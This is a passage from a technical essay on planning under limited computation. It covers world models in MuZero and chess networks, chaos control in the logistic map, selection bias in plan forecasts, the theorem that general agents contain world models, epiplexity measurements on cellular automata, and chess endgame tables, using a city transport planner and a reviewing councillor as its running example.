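On this scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one, so search adds a great deal. But a good value function can also account for consequences that a short search would not reach. One example is a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break. A short search would show only that the stronger side has not broken through yet. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, a 2024 report on Leela Chess Zero's networks, describes a position in which one of the networks finds the only move that reaches a fortress and evaluates the position as a draw.

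A reviewer who asks why the program chose a move gets an estimated chance of winning. A program that searches can also show the replies it predicts, which a strong player can follow on a board, though MuZero's hidden states need not correspond to any board. The percentage also omits some information about the game. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate that Stockfish found as a 100% chance of winning, so their network's training did not distinguish a mate in two moves from a mate in twenty. The network also receives only the current position, so they needed a workaround for the rule that a game is drawn when the same position occurs three times.

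Researchers now apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict future observations and actions together, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026). Developers can train these models on ordinary video as well as on recordings of robots. An agent can then use the model to compare actions before it acts, or to improve its policy by practising in simulated situations. Zhu also discusses language models as implicit world models, since their training text describes many actions and their results.

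Zhu stresses that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Some predict what a camera will record, while others, such as MuZero, predict only an internal representation. A reviewer can at least watch a predicted video, although a realistic video may still be a wrong forecast. Zhu lists evaluating world models for decision-making as one of the field's remaining challenges.

### Correcting as one goes

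A planner that can observe and act repeatedly may not need a long forecast. A standard example is the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r·x·(1 − x). At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic. It has a fixed point, a value it leaves unchanged, at 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7436. Near this point, each step multiplies a small deviation by 2 − r = −1.9, so x alternates sides and moves further away each time. An error of one billionth in measuring x grows to a hundredth in about 25 steps.

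Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, well-timed changes to a parameter can keep such a system where it would not stay by itself. In the logistic map the parameter is r. Near the fixed point, raising r by a small amount δ for one step adds about x(1 − x)δ, or 0.19δ, to the next value. If the present deviation is d, the next one will be about

−1.9d + 0.19δ,

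which is zero when δ is about 10d. A deviation of 0.01 therefore calls for raising r by about 0.1 for one step. *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017), which applies the method to this map at r = 3.9, has a general formula that gives 0.0997. The cancellation is only approximate, because the calculation ignores the map's curvature, but the controller can correct what remains at the next step:

| Step | Deviation without control | Deviation with control | Change to r for the next step |
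|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | +0.0997 |
| 1 | −0.0194 | −0.0009 | −0.0088 |
| 2 | +0.0354 | −0.000007 | −0.00007 |

As long as the controller works, x will be close to 0.7436 a million steps from now, even though nobody could forecast the uncontrolled path that far. The controller replaces one long forecast with many one-step forecasts. The department's policy of lengthening the green light whenever more than twenty cars are waiting works the same way.

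A small correction works only when x is already close to the fixed point. Otherwise, the controller leaves r alone and waits, as *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) explains. If r may change by at most 0.1, the window of x values where a correction works is about 0.02 wide, and a path spread evenly between 0 and 1 would land in it about once in 50 steps. In an example at r = 3.8, *The Control of Dynamical Systems* caps the changes at 0.1% of r. By the same estimate, the average wait would then be more than a thousand steps.

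Small corrections also cannot hold x at an arbitrary value. Keeping x at 0.6 would require changing r to 2.5, which is too large a change to count as a correction and makes it a different system. The controller can choose only among motions the system could already follow, though there may be many. For example, the task in *The Control of Dynamical Systems* is to hold the map in repeating cycles of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps in turn. Random disturbances can push the system out of the range where corrections work, a problem that *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* examines. Correction cannot help with a decision that nobody can revise, such as demolishing a bridge.

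The reviewer can check the controller's calculation in one line: −1.9 × 0.01 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0. The check doesn't require a forecast of the path, but it depends on accurate measurements and timely corrections. For more complicated systems, engineers use stability certificates for the same purpose.

### Preferring plans that are easy to predict

A planner can also make forecasting easier by choosing what it has to forecast. Wolfram observes that people have built much of science and technology around computationally reducible phenomena.

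The transport department could install the same signal programme at every junction, so that experience at one is a guide to the others. It could isolate the junctions by leaving enough room between them for the longest queue. Retiming one would then hardly affect the next, and 21 simulator runs could replace a million. It could also keep the plan short by running a four-week trial and then deciding again. Near the logistic map's fixed point, an error grows about 25-fold in five steps and about 600-fold in ten, so halving the length of a plan can reduce its uncertainty by far more than half.

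To choose without simulating everything, a planner needs a list of possible plans and an estimate of how reliable its forecast is for each. It then rejects or marks down the plans with unreliable forecasts. MuZero does something similar without being designed to. Its search starts from the moves its policy already favours, and *What model does MuZero learn?* found that this steers it towards actions for which its model is more accurate.

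The most predictable plan may not be a good one. For example, signals that are identical everywhere will suit some junctions badly. Sometimes no predictable plan exists. Wolfram makes a similar point about science, where people studying nature often have to study things that turn out to be irreducible.

A reviewer can often see the features that make a plan predictable, such as an end date or a long stretch of road between two junctions, without seeing any forecast. But the planner may be able to predict plans that the reviewer can't. A large trained network might forecast the effects of an intricate scheme quite well even though no councillor could follow them. If the council wants schemes whose effects it can predict itself, it has to make that a condition.

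### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

A planner can choose by predicted consequences and still predict them badly. Suppose that none of the department's schemes would change the average journey time, and that each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two minutes. If the department compares 27 schemes, the best forecast will show a saving of about four minutes on average. If it compares all 1,048,576 variants, the best will show nearly ten. The forecasts are right on average across all the schemes, but the department picks the one that looks best, so it favours schemes whose savings its model overestimates.

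When the schemes do differ, the one the planner picks is usually better than average, but its predicted result still tends to be too high. A more thorough search through an inaccurate model can therefore raise the predicted result more than the actual one. MuZero's results are consistent with this, though they do not prove it. In Go, its learned model matched a perfect one even when the search ran for about ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. In Atari video games, the benefit of further search levelled off at about 100 paths per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate in Atari.

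A planner can correct for the exaggeration if it knows the typical size of its errors. Suppose the true savings of possible schemes average zero and have a standard deviation of two minutes. The department should then multiply each forecast saving by 2²/(2² + e²), where e is the standard deviation of the forecast's error in minutes. A forecast of four minutes with an error of four minutes shrinks to 0.8 minutes, while a forecast of two minutes with an error of one minute shrinks only to 1.6, so the more predictable scheme now has the larger expected saving. Someone who wants only the best average result therefore still has a reason to prefer predictable plans.

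A planner can also choose the right plan while wrongly estimating how well it will turn out. If a chess network overrated every move by ten percentage points, it would still pick the same move, because only the order of the scores matters. A reviewer should therefore not treat the forecast for the chosen plan as unbiased. A new forecast from a model with independent errors would remove the bias that comes from picking the plan with the highest score, and the reviewer would need it only for that plan. Rerunning the same model would repeat any error built into it.

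A planner can use consequences to guide a choice without a full simulation, but planners differ greatly in how they can support that choice. Suppose the department defends one scheme by saying that a longer green light lets through more cars than arrive. A councillor who doubts this can go to the junction and count. For another scheme, the department has only a trained network's score of 71, compared with 64 for the present streets. The network may well be better at judging traffic, but the councillor can't work out from its score what to count.

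## What a capable planner must know about its world

The councillor who gets only a network's scores of 71 and 64 might still learn something by giving the network other choices to make. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent performs nearly optimally on a wide enough range of multi-step tasks, the probability that each action leads to each result can be roughly estimated from its choices. The paper calls any approximation of these one-step probabilities a world model.

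In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by responding to what it senses, without learning an explicit model. Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any agent able to handle long and varied tasks must have learned at least an implicit model. They claim only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent consults it when it acts.

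### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, whose current state the agent can always see. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For a single junction, the states might be a short queue and a long one, and the actions a normal green light and a long one. P could then be the probability that a long green light turns a long queue into a short one.

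A goal is a sequence of n subgoals, where n is the goal's depth. For example, "eventually give a long queue a long green light, then have a short queue at the next step" has depth two. A goal can also include alternative sequences, and its depth is then the length of the longest one.

The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to the stated depth with at least 90% of the highest possible probability. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal only half the time, the agent needs to achieve it at least 45% of the time.

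### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Suppose a long green light clears a long queue with probability 0.7, and someone wants to find this number from the agent's choices alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a number of trials, say ten. In each trial the agent waits for a long queue and gives it a long green light, and the queue either clears or doesn't.
2. Offer the agent a goal with two alternatives. If it starts with one particular action, it succeeds only if at most k of the ten trials clear the queue. If it starts with another, it succeeds only if more than k do.
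3. Record the agent's first action, which shows the alternative it has picked.
4. Raise k from zero until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k", then divide that k by the number of trials.

The agent can't influence how a trial turns out, so it does best by picking the likelier alternative. A perfect agent picks "more than six" when k is 6, because that has a probability of 0.65. It switches when k is 7, because "more than seven" has a probability of only 0.38, so the estimate is 7/10 = 0.7. This matches the true probability only by luck, because any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would cause a switch at the same point.

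A less capable agent may switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.4, it could still pick "more than seven", because 0.38 is more than 60% of the 0.62 it could have achieved. The estimate would then be 0.8. An agent with δ = 0.1 could not make this mistake.

The questioner needs only the first action, so nobody has to carry out the trials. For 50 trials, the questioner can start with a k in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes about six questions instead of one for every k.

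### How accurate the recovered model is

Each trial adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one, so 50 trials make a goal of depth 101. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the top is 0.5 and the bottom is 100 × 0.9 = 90, which gives √0.0056, or about 0.075. Other values give these bounds:

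| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper cuts the possible error to a tenth. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 10,001 reveals P more accurately than a much more reliable agent at depth 101.

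In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability. An event with a 1% chance per trial has about a 61% chance of never happening in 50 trials. Even a perfect agent will therefore pick "never" over "at least once", just as it would if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or reliability may not have to learn rare transitions. If an action's result is certain, however, the bound is zero and the procedure recovers the probability exactly.

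### Experiments with small artificial worlds

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They used simpler questions, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the chance of success, P, is 0.3, for example, a perfect agent prefers one success (30%) to four failures in a row (24%), but prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success. From those two choices, one can work out that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

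The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth of the questions beyond 100 barely reduced the error, but training the agents more did reduce it. The remaining error probably came from the agents' mistaken beliefs, which the questions recovered accurately.

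Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the error still fell as they became more capable. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate. Its guarantee is weaker because the error it allows never falls below the average failure rate, however many trials the questions involve.

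The experiment has two weaknesses. The agents, like MuZero, had an explicit model by design, so the results don't show that agents built without a model acquire one. The errors are also less impressive than they look, because the probabilities being predicted are small. The probabilities of an action's 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. If the reported figures are averages over all the transitions, as the paper describes them, predicting zero for every transition would have given an average error of 0.05. The agents with 500 or 2,000 training steps had larger errors than that.

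### Short-sighted, random and partly blind agents

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on P. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. If it gives a long queue a long green light, a long green must be at least as likely to clear the queue as a normal one, but the two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.2, or both could be 0.3.

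The original theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. The method fails at one half because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or question can still achieve half the best success rate, even though its choices contain no information about P. Below one half, the questioner has to find out how often the agent picks each alternative, and the bound is looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101.

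Cifuentes proves the same bound for agents that see their environment only partly. Surprisingly, the bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the test goals refer to the true states. An agent that moves at random will eventually complete the trials without noticing, so it only has to pick the likelier alternative at the start, and for that it must know P.

If the goals refer to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds. When every state looks the same, an agent can perform perfectly on such goals while knowing nothing about the underlying probabilities. Nayebi likewise points out that different hidden rules can produce the same observable behaviour. Nayebi proves that in these environments a capable agent needs a memory that separates histories with different likely futures. A transport department judged by measured queues is closer to this case than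 to one where the goals refer to true states.

### From one step to distant consequences

Several proposals for making AI safe involve checking an agent's plans against an accurate model of its environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract such a model from the agent itself, and that the model would become more accurate as the agent became better at long tasks. But the reviewer would then have only the rule for one step. If the process is irreducible, the reviewer could not use that rule to predict a distant outcome quickly.

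One example is a ring of 64 cells on which an agent can, at each step, either flip one cell or let Rule 30 run once. This environment has 2^64 states, its rule never changes, and flips can turn any row into any other, so it meets the theorem's conditions. Because nothing in it is random, a reviewer who questioned a capable enough agent could work out the exact effect of every action from its choices. The reviewer would then have recovered Rule 30, but would still know no better way to find the row a million steps later than to run the rule.

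In a small environment, the one-step rule can be enough. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a 20-state environment needs a table of only 20 × 20 probabilities. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and multiplying the result by itself gives those for four. Nineteen doublings cover more than half a million steps, and the reviewer can reach a million with about 150,000 multiplications in all. The same shortcut exists for the ring, but it takes far more computation than the full simulation. A single doubling would take about 1.8 × 10^19 look-ups, while running Rule 30 for a million steps takes 64 million cell updates.

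The questions don't test distant foresight either. In this procedure, a goal of depth 101 consists of 50 repetitions of the same one-step trial. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only about n of them for each transition. An agent could handle all of these well and have no idea what a scheme would do to a city over a year.

The full assumption is much more demanding because it includes goals such as making a particular cell of the ring 1 after a hundred steps of Rule 30. Richens and colleagues define an agent by its choices and put no limit on the computing it may do before making them. In an irreducible environment, a planner with limited computing power may never meet the full assumption.

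Where results are random, small errors in the one-step model can also add up. Suppose each step has two possible results and the model's probabilities are wrong by 0.0075. Adding the errors over 100 steps shows that the error in the probability of any later event is at most 0.75. A more precise calculation, which counts only the first step where the model's result differs from the world's, lowers this limit to 1 − 0.9925^100, or about 0.53. Under either limit, the forecast could still be useless for approving a plan.

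The effect depends on what the reviewer wants to know. If a car arrives with probability 0.5 at each step and the model's estimate is 0.4925, it predicts 49.25 arrivals in 100 steps instead of 50, which hardly matters. Rare events are more of a problem because, under the bound at depth 101, the model can treat an accident with a 1% chance per step as impossible, although the chance of at least one accident over 100 steps is 63%.

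### What a reviewer would still have to establish

The extraction procedure depends on repeated trials, so the theorem requires that the agent be able to reach every state from every other. A city can't return to its earlier state after demolishing a bridge, and nobody can undo a fatal accident. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions, which a reviewer has the most reason to check. The probabilities must also stay constant, but a real city gains new housing and its drivers change their habits.

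The reviewer also has to know that the agent is competent. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose by a fixed rule based on the current state and the goal. They prove that any imperfect agent of this kind will exceed any given failure rate below 100% once the goals are deep enough. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, by checking whether the range of probabilities implied by its choices contains the true probability.

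In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. The check can show where an agent is reliable, but it requires the true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or past records. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can mislead, because if an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as competent.

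Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts consistently on false beliefs, the procedure still recovers the agent's own model. Had the council questioned the transport department's network this way, it might have learned that, in the network's model, a long green light clears a long queue 70% of the time. A councillor could check that figure at the junction, unlike the score of 71.

Nayebi shows that even exact one-step probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened on the same occasion under a different action. Suppose normal and long green lights each clear the queue half the time. The two settings might succeed on the same occasions, so that the choice never matters, or on opposite occasions, so that it always does. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a council can't use them to find out whether the other setting would have helped on a bad morning.

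The theorem also bounds only the model's accuracy, not its description length or readability. Suppose the city has 20 junctions, each with a long or short queue. This gives 2^20 states, and the full table for a single action contains 2^40, or about a trillion, probabilities. At six questions per probability and a million answers per second, recovering the table would take about 76 days, and no councillor could read it. The ring of 64 cells has a far larger table, but Rule 30 describes it in eight entries. The theorem doesn't establish whether a similarly short rule generates the city's trillion probabilities, or how to find one.

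## Why a planner with less computation needs a larger model

Even if someone found a short rule that generates the city's trillion probabilities, the transport department might not have time to run it. The department would then need a model that reaches a forecast in fewer steps. Such a model is usually longer because it has to store results that the short rule would recompute each time.

### Buying speed with size

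Rule 30 on a ring of 64 cells is a simple case. The rule's own table of eight entries covers one step. A cell's value after four steps depends on nine cells, so a table with 2^9 = 512 entries gives it in a single look-up. A planner that wants the row 48 steps ahead can use either table, or a larger one:

| Steps covered by one look-up | Entries in the table | Rounds of look-ups | Look-ups in all |
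|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 48 | 3,072 |
| 4 | 512 | 12 | 768 |
| 12 | 33,554,432 | 4 | 256 |
| 48 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 | 64 |

At one bit per entry, the 12-step table fits in about four megabytes, while the 48-step table would fill more than two million terabytes. Someone also has to compute the entries beforehand, though only once. Longer jumps require fewer look-ups but more cells per look-up. Reading the extra cells offsets part of the saving for a machine that reads one cell at a time, but not for one that reads many at once.

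These tables grow so fast because they work for any rule, however irregular its behaviour. If a process has regularities, a list of them can be far shorter than a table. John Conway's Game of Life, for example, runs on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. If the board is otherwise empty, a glider's position 1,000 steps later can be found by moving it 250 cells diagonally.

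On a busier board, the forecaster also has to know about blocks that stay put, patterns that oscillate, guns that fire gliders, and what happens when any of these collide. Just 20 kinds of object have 210 possible pairings, each with many distances and angles. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the Game of Life to argue that an observer with enough computing power needs only the two-sentence rule, while one with less has to learn the objects and their collisions, which takes a longer description. They expect the number of patterns worth knowing to grow with the board but have not proved it.

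### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

To measure how much structure an observer can use, Finzi and colleagues fix a time limit T and consider every program that can assign probabilities to the possible data within it. If a program gives the actual data a probability p, someone who has the program needs log₂(1/p) more bits to write the data down. A probability of 1/8, for instance, costs three bits. The best program P* is the one that minimises the total

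|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data, and E is the average over the data that might occur. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is therefore the part of the data that the observer can explain with a model, and time-bounded entropy is the part that still looks random.

Suppose that three programs are available for predicting a record of the city's traffic (the numbers are invented):

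| Program | Length in bits | Bits still needed for the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily averages | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | one second |
| List of local patterns | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | one minute |
| Simulation of every driver | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | one year |

An observer with one second has to use the averages, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. With one minute it is 3,000 bits, because the list of patterns now gives the smallest total. With a year it drops to 500 bits. The traffic record is the same throughout, so epiplexity depends on the observer's time limit as well as the data.

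A record of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because "every sequence is equally likely" is a very short model and a longer model wouldn't predict the tosses any better. The tosses have maximum entropy. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little epiplexity or entropy.

Pseudorandom generators are a harder case. Such a program stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and the seed together are short. But an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) cannot recover the seed, and so cannot use this short description. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

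Sometimes a planner is given the short program that generated its data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) discusses a simulator that generates market crises for training a risk model. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has to discover their structure. If it also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply. But a learner that has no time to run the code still needs the patterns in the prices.

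Experiments suggest that data can have much more epiplexity than anyone has proved. Finzi and colleagues show that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, the epiplexity of some data of length n grows at least as fast as log n. For a million bits of data, log₂ n is only about 20. They acknowledge that this is very little structure, so the case for large models has to rest on measurements.

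### Reading model size off a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. Storing each of a network's parameters would exaggerate its description length, especially if a large network had learned little, so they instead estimate how many bits it would take to describe the training that produced the network.

A network's loss is the average number of bits required to encode the next token, or unit of data, with it. The simpler of the two estimates is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.4 bits over a million tokens, the area is half of 0.6 × 1,000,000, or 300,000 bits. If the same straight-line drop happens over the first thousand tokens and the loss then stays at 0.4, the area is 300 bits. If the loss never falls, the area is zero.

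The area makes sense as a measure because one person can use the network to send data to another. Both start with the same untrained network. For each token, the sender transmits only the bits that the network fails to predict, and both then train on that token, so their networks remain identical. By the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the data with the trained network, is an estimate of the number needed to describe the network.

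This subtraction is a heuristic. The more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network, and the code length includes only the difference between their predictions. This method takes two to ten times as long as the subtraction. The subtraction typically gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets similarly.

Both estimates count a planner's past training towards the time limit. They can also miss a short program that training fails to find. A developer can't easily use them to steer a network towards a smaller model, because direct training would need a signal that takes little computation to calculate for each batch of data. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither estimate provides one.

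### Three rules of equal simplicity

Finzi and colleagues measured the epiplexity of three cellular automata. To get past the initial transients, they ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random row of 64 cells. The result became the starting row, from which a network had to predict the row 48 steps later. The networks were transformers, the type behind current language models, with one to nine layers and widths from 16 to 512. The estimates are for a data set of 100 million tokens of end rows.

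| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT left | low | low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | medium | high |

The networks learned Rule 15 almost at once. Each step copies the row one place to the right and swaps 0s and 1s. After 48 steps the swaps cancel out, so the answer is the starting row moved 48 places to the right, which can be found without simulating each step.

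On Rule 30, the loss did not fall, and larger networks did no better than small ones because there were no usable regularities to store. Rule 54 differs from Rule 30 only in which cell stands outside the OR, yet its loss kept falling slowly as compute increased, and the networks stored a lot of structure. The length of a rule is therefore a poor guide to how large a model must be to predict its results quickly.

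The networks failed to predict Rule 30 at 48 steps with those budgets. But in another experiment, a transformer learned to predict eight steps of Rule 30 as well as possible, although it could not fully learn to work backwards from the result. Finzi and colleagues also wrote a program showing that a transformer can carry out one step of any of the 256 rules. So the networks could represent the rule, but they could not apply it 48 times in a single pass or find another way to get the same result.

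Suppose a planner doesn't have enough computation to run every step of a plan's consequences. If those consequences behave like Rule 54, it can make up for some of the missing computation with a larger model. But no model of any size is good enough if they behave like Rule 30, and the planner is then in the same position as its reviewer.

### When a network can take the steps one by one

In a follow-up, Finzi and colleagues had networks predict 64 steps of Rule 54. Some had to give the final row directly. Others could reach it in 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal jumps, writing out the row after each jump and using it to predict the next.

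At first, more compute improved the direct networks' predictions and raised their epiplexity. Then, at a certain compute budget, the networks with 16 jumps suddenly became the better choice, and both the epiplexity and the total description length dropped sharply. Each of the 16 jumps covers only four steps, so each new cell depends on just nine old ones. These networks probably learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. Below that budget, they did worse than the direct networks, apparently because they had too little compute to unroll the whole process.

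The networks with 2, 4 or 8 jumps never had an advantage. Their jumps were still at least eight steps long, and the extra work of writing out more rows probably outweighed what they saved on each prediction. Access to intermediate steps therefore helps a planner only if the steps are small enough to be simple and it can compute enough of them.

Finzi and colleagues interpret the direct networks' growing epiplexity as knowledge of gliders and their collisions. That fits the known behaviour of Rule 54, but they measured only the amount of structure, and an equal amount of some other structure would give the same figure. A reviewer who knew a model's epiplexity would know roughly how much structure it contained, but not what that structure was.

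The experiment also shows that a planner with less computation does not always have a larger model. A planner with hardly any computation has a small model and poor forecasts. With more computation, it can find and store more regularities. The short rule becomes the better model only when the planner has enough computation for the full run. A planner with less computation than that needs a model larger than the short rule to predict about as well.

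Finzi and colleagues think the sudden drop is uncommon because observers rarely have enough computation to use the short rule. For natural data such as text, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. From published measurements of language models, they derive that epiplexity grows roughly as T^0.19 when compute is scarce, so ten times the compute gives a model about one and a half times as long. A simulation of basic physics might explain the same data with a much shorter program, but they think it would take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform.

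For a fixed data set, the growth eventually levels off. For a trillion tokens of language, the formula gives a limit of about 9 × 10^10 bits, or 11 gigabytes. This figure comes from the simpler estimate, which tends to be too high, and assumes that present trends continue. Even a tenth of it would fill several hundred thousand printed pages.

### Hidden causes and long-run patterns

A planner may need a larger model than the process itself even when it has enough computation to run the rule. Suppose drivers know where they are going but the department sees only the queues. To predict the traffic, the department has to infer the destinations, which the drivers never have to do.

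Finzi and colleagues tested a small version of this problem. They ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the networks. Hiding h cells leaves 2^h possible starts. The networks eventually predicted as well as the missing information allowed, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h. They behaved as if they tried every start and discarded those that conflicted with the part of the end row already revealed. Their epiplexity also grew with h, since they had to learn this method of inference as well as the rule.

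In a second test, the network saw sequences generated from a random table, which gave the probability of each of eight symbols following each of the others. Generating a sequence only requires looking up these probabilities. When part of the table was missing from its input, the network also had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the table was missing, because the network then had to both look up and estimate probabilities.

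A system's long-run patterns can also take longer to describe than its equations. The Lorenz system, for example, is chaotic but consists of three short equations. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict its state so far ahead that an initial error would have grown by a factor of about 10^13. Knowing the starting state made almost no difference to the network's loss, but the network still learned roughly how often the system visits each region of a butterfly-shaped set. With enough compute, a planner could derive this shape from the equations, but otherwise it has to store the shape.

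Physicists make a similar exchange when they train a network to imitate a slow simulator. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) suggests that the network may lose only fine details that the later analysis could not have used. Such an approximation is good enough for a planner whose choice doesn't depend on those details.

### Chess endings worked out in advance

Chess endgame tables are an extreme case of using a larger model to reduce computation. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, while an endgame table stores the result of every position with only a few pieces left, so a program can play these endings perfectly by looking up each move.

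The usual way to build a table is to work backwards:

1. Mark every position in which the player to move is already checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

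For king and queen against king, there are 64 × 63 × 62 ways to place the pieces and either player can be next to move, so there are about half a million cases, including illegal ones. Every additional piece multiplies the number by about 60. The widely used Syzygy tables, which reached seven pieces in 2018, cover more than 400 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes. Even compressed to roughly a third of a bit per position, the tables are tens of billions of times longer than the rules.

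The longest forced win among positions with up to seven pieces takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A short search could not find the first move by looking ahead to checkmate. The table gives that move immediately, but without a reason a person could follow, because it stores the results of the computation without the lines of play that led to them.

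A planner can win some chess endings without a table. Beginners can learn in a few sentences to win with king and queen against king by driving the enemy king to the edge, bringing up their own king, and avoiding stalemate. This method wins, though it may take more moves than necessary. The size of the model therefore depends on how well the planner has to play. A reviewer who can accept a slightly slower win may be able to approve a short rule instead of a table.

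Networks such as AlphaZero's, which contain tens of millions of parameters, are larger than the short rules but smaller than the table. AlphaZero's developers supplied only the rules and a short training procedure, and Finzi and colleagues argue that computation produced the information in the network. With unlimited compute, the best strategy would contain little information, because a short program could work it out by trying every continuation.

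### Good policies that fit in no small circuit

Some simply described problems, though not necessarily all, have a good policy of manageable size even if finding it takes a long time. For example, it can be very difficult to colour the points of a map-like network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but a colouring is easy to write down once found.

Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) proved in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that, under a standard assumption, there is a family of decision problems with short descriptions but no short good policies. Each state in these problems is a string of bits, and each bit's next value depends on only a few of the current bits and the planner's action, much as in a cellular automaton. They measured a policy's size by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a Boolean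 circuit that computes it. Such circuits can represent any of the usual kinds of policy, including neural networks.

The construction uses an interactive proof, a conversation in which a powerful prover, Merlin, tries to convince a verifier, Arthur, that a statement is true. Arthur has limited computing power but can toss coins to choose questions that Merlin can't predict. Merlin can always convince Arthur of a true statement, but will almost certainly fail to convince him of a false one, whatever he replies. Such proofs provably exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

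Allender and colleagues turn the conversation into a planning problem in which the planner plays Merlin. The state is the current contents of Arthur's memory. At each step, Arthur does a little computing, tosses a coin, or receives a bit from Merlin, and the planner's two actions are to send a 0 or a 1. The planner gets a reward only if it convinces Arthur, so its maximum expected reward is the probability that an ideal Merlin convinces Arthur.

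Suppose a small circuit could play Merlin well. A larger circuit containing both Arthur and this Merlin could then take a statement and run the conversation many times. If this Merlin achieved even a hundredth of the best possible success rate on a true statement, Arthur would almost certainly be convinced at least once in 500 conversations. He would almost never be convinced of a false statement. The larger circuit would therefore decide whether the statement was true, and it would still be of polynomial size.

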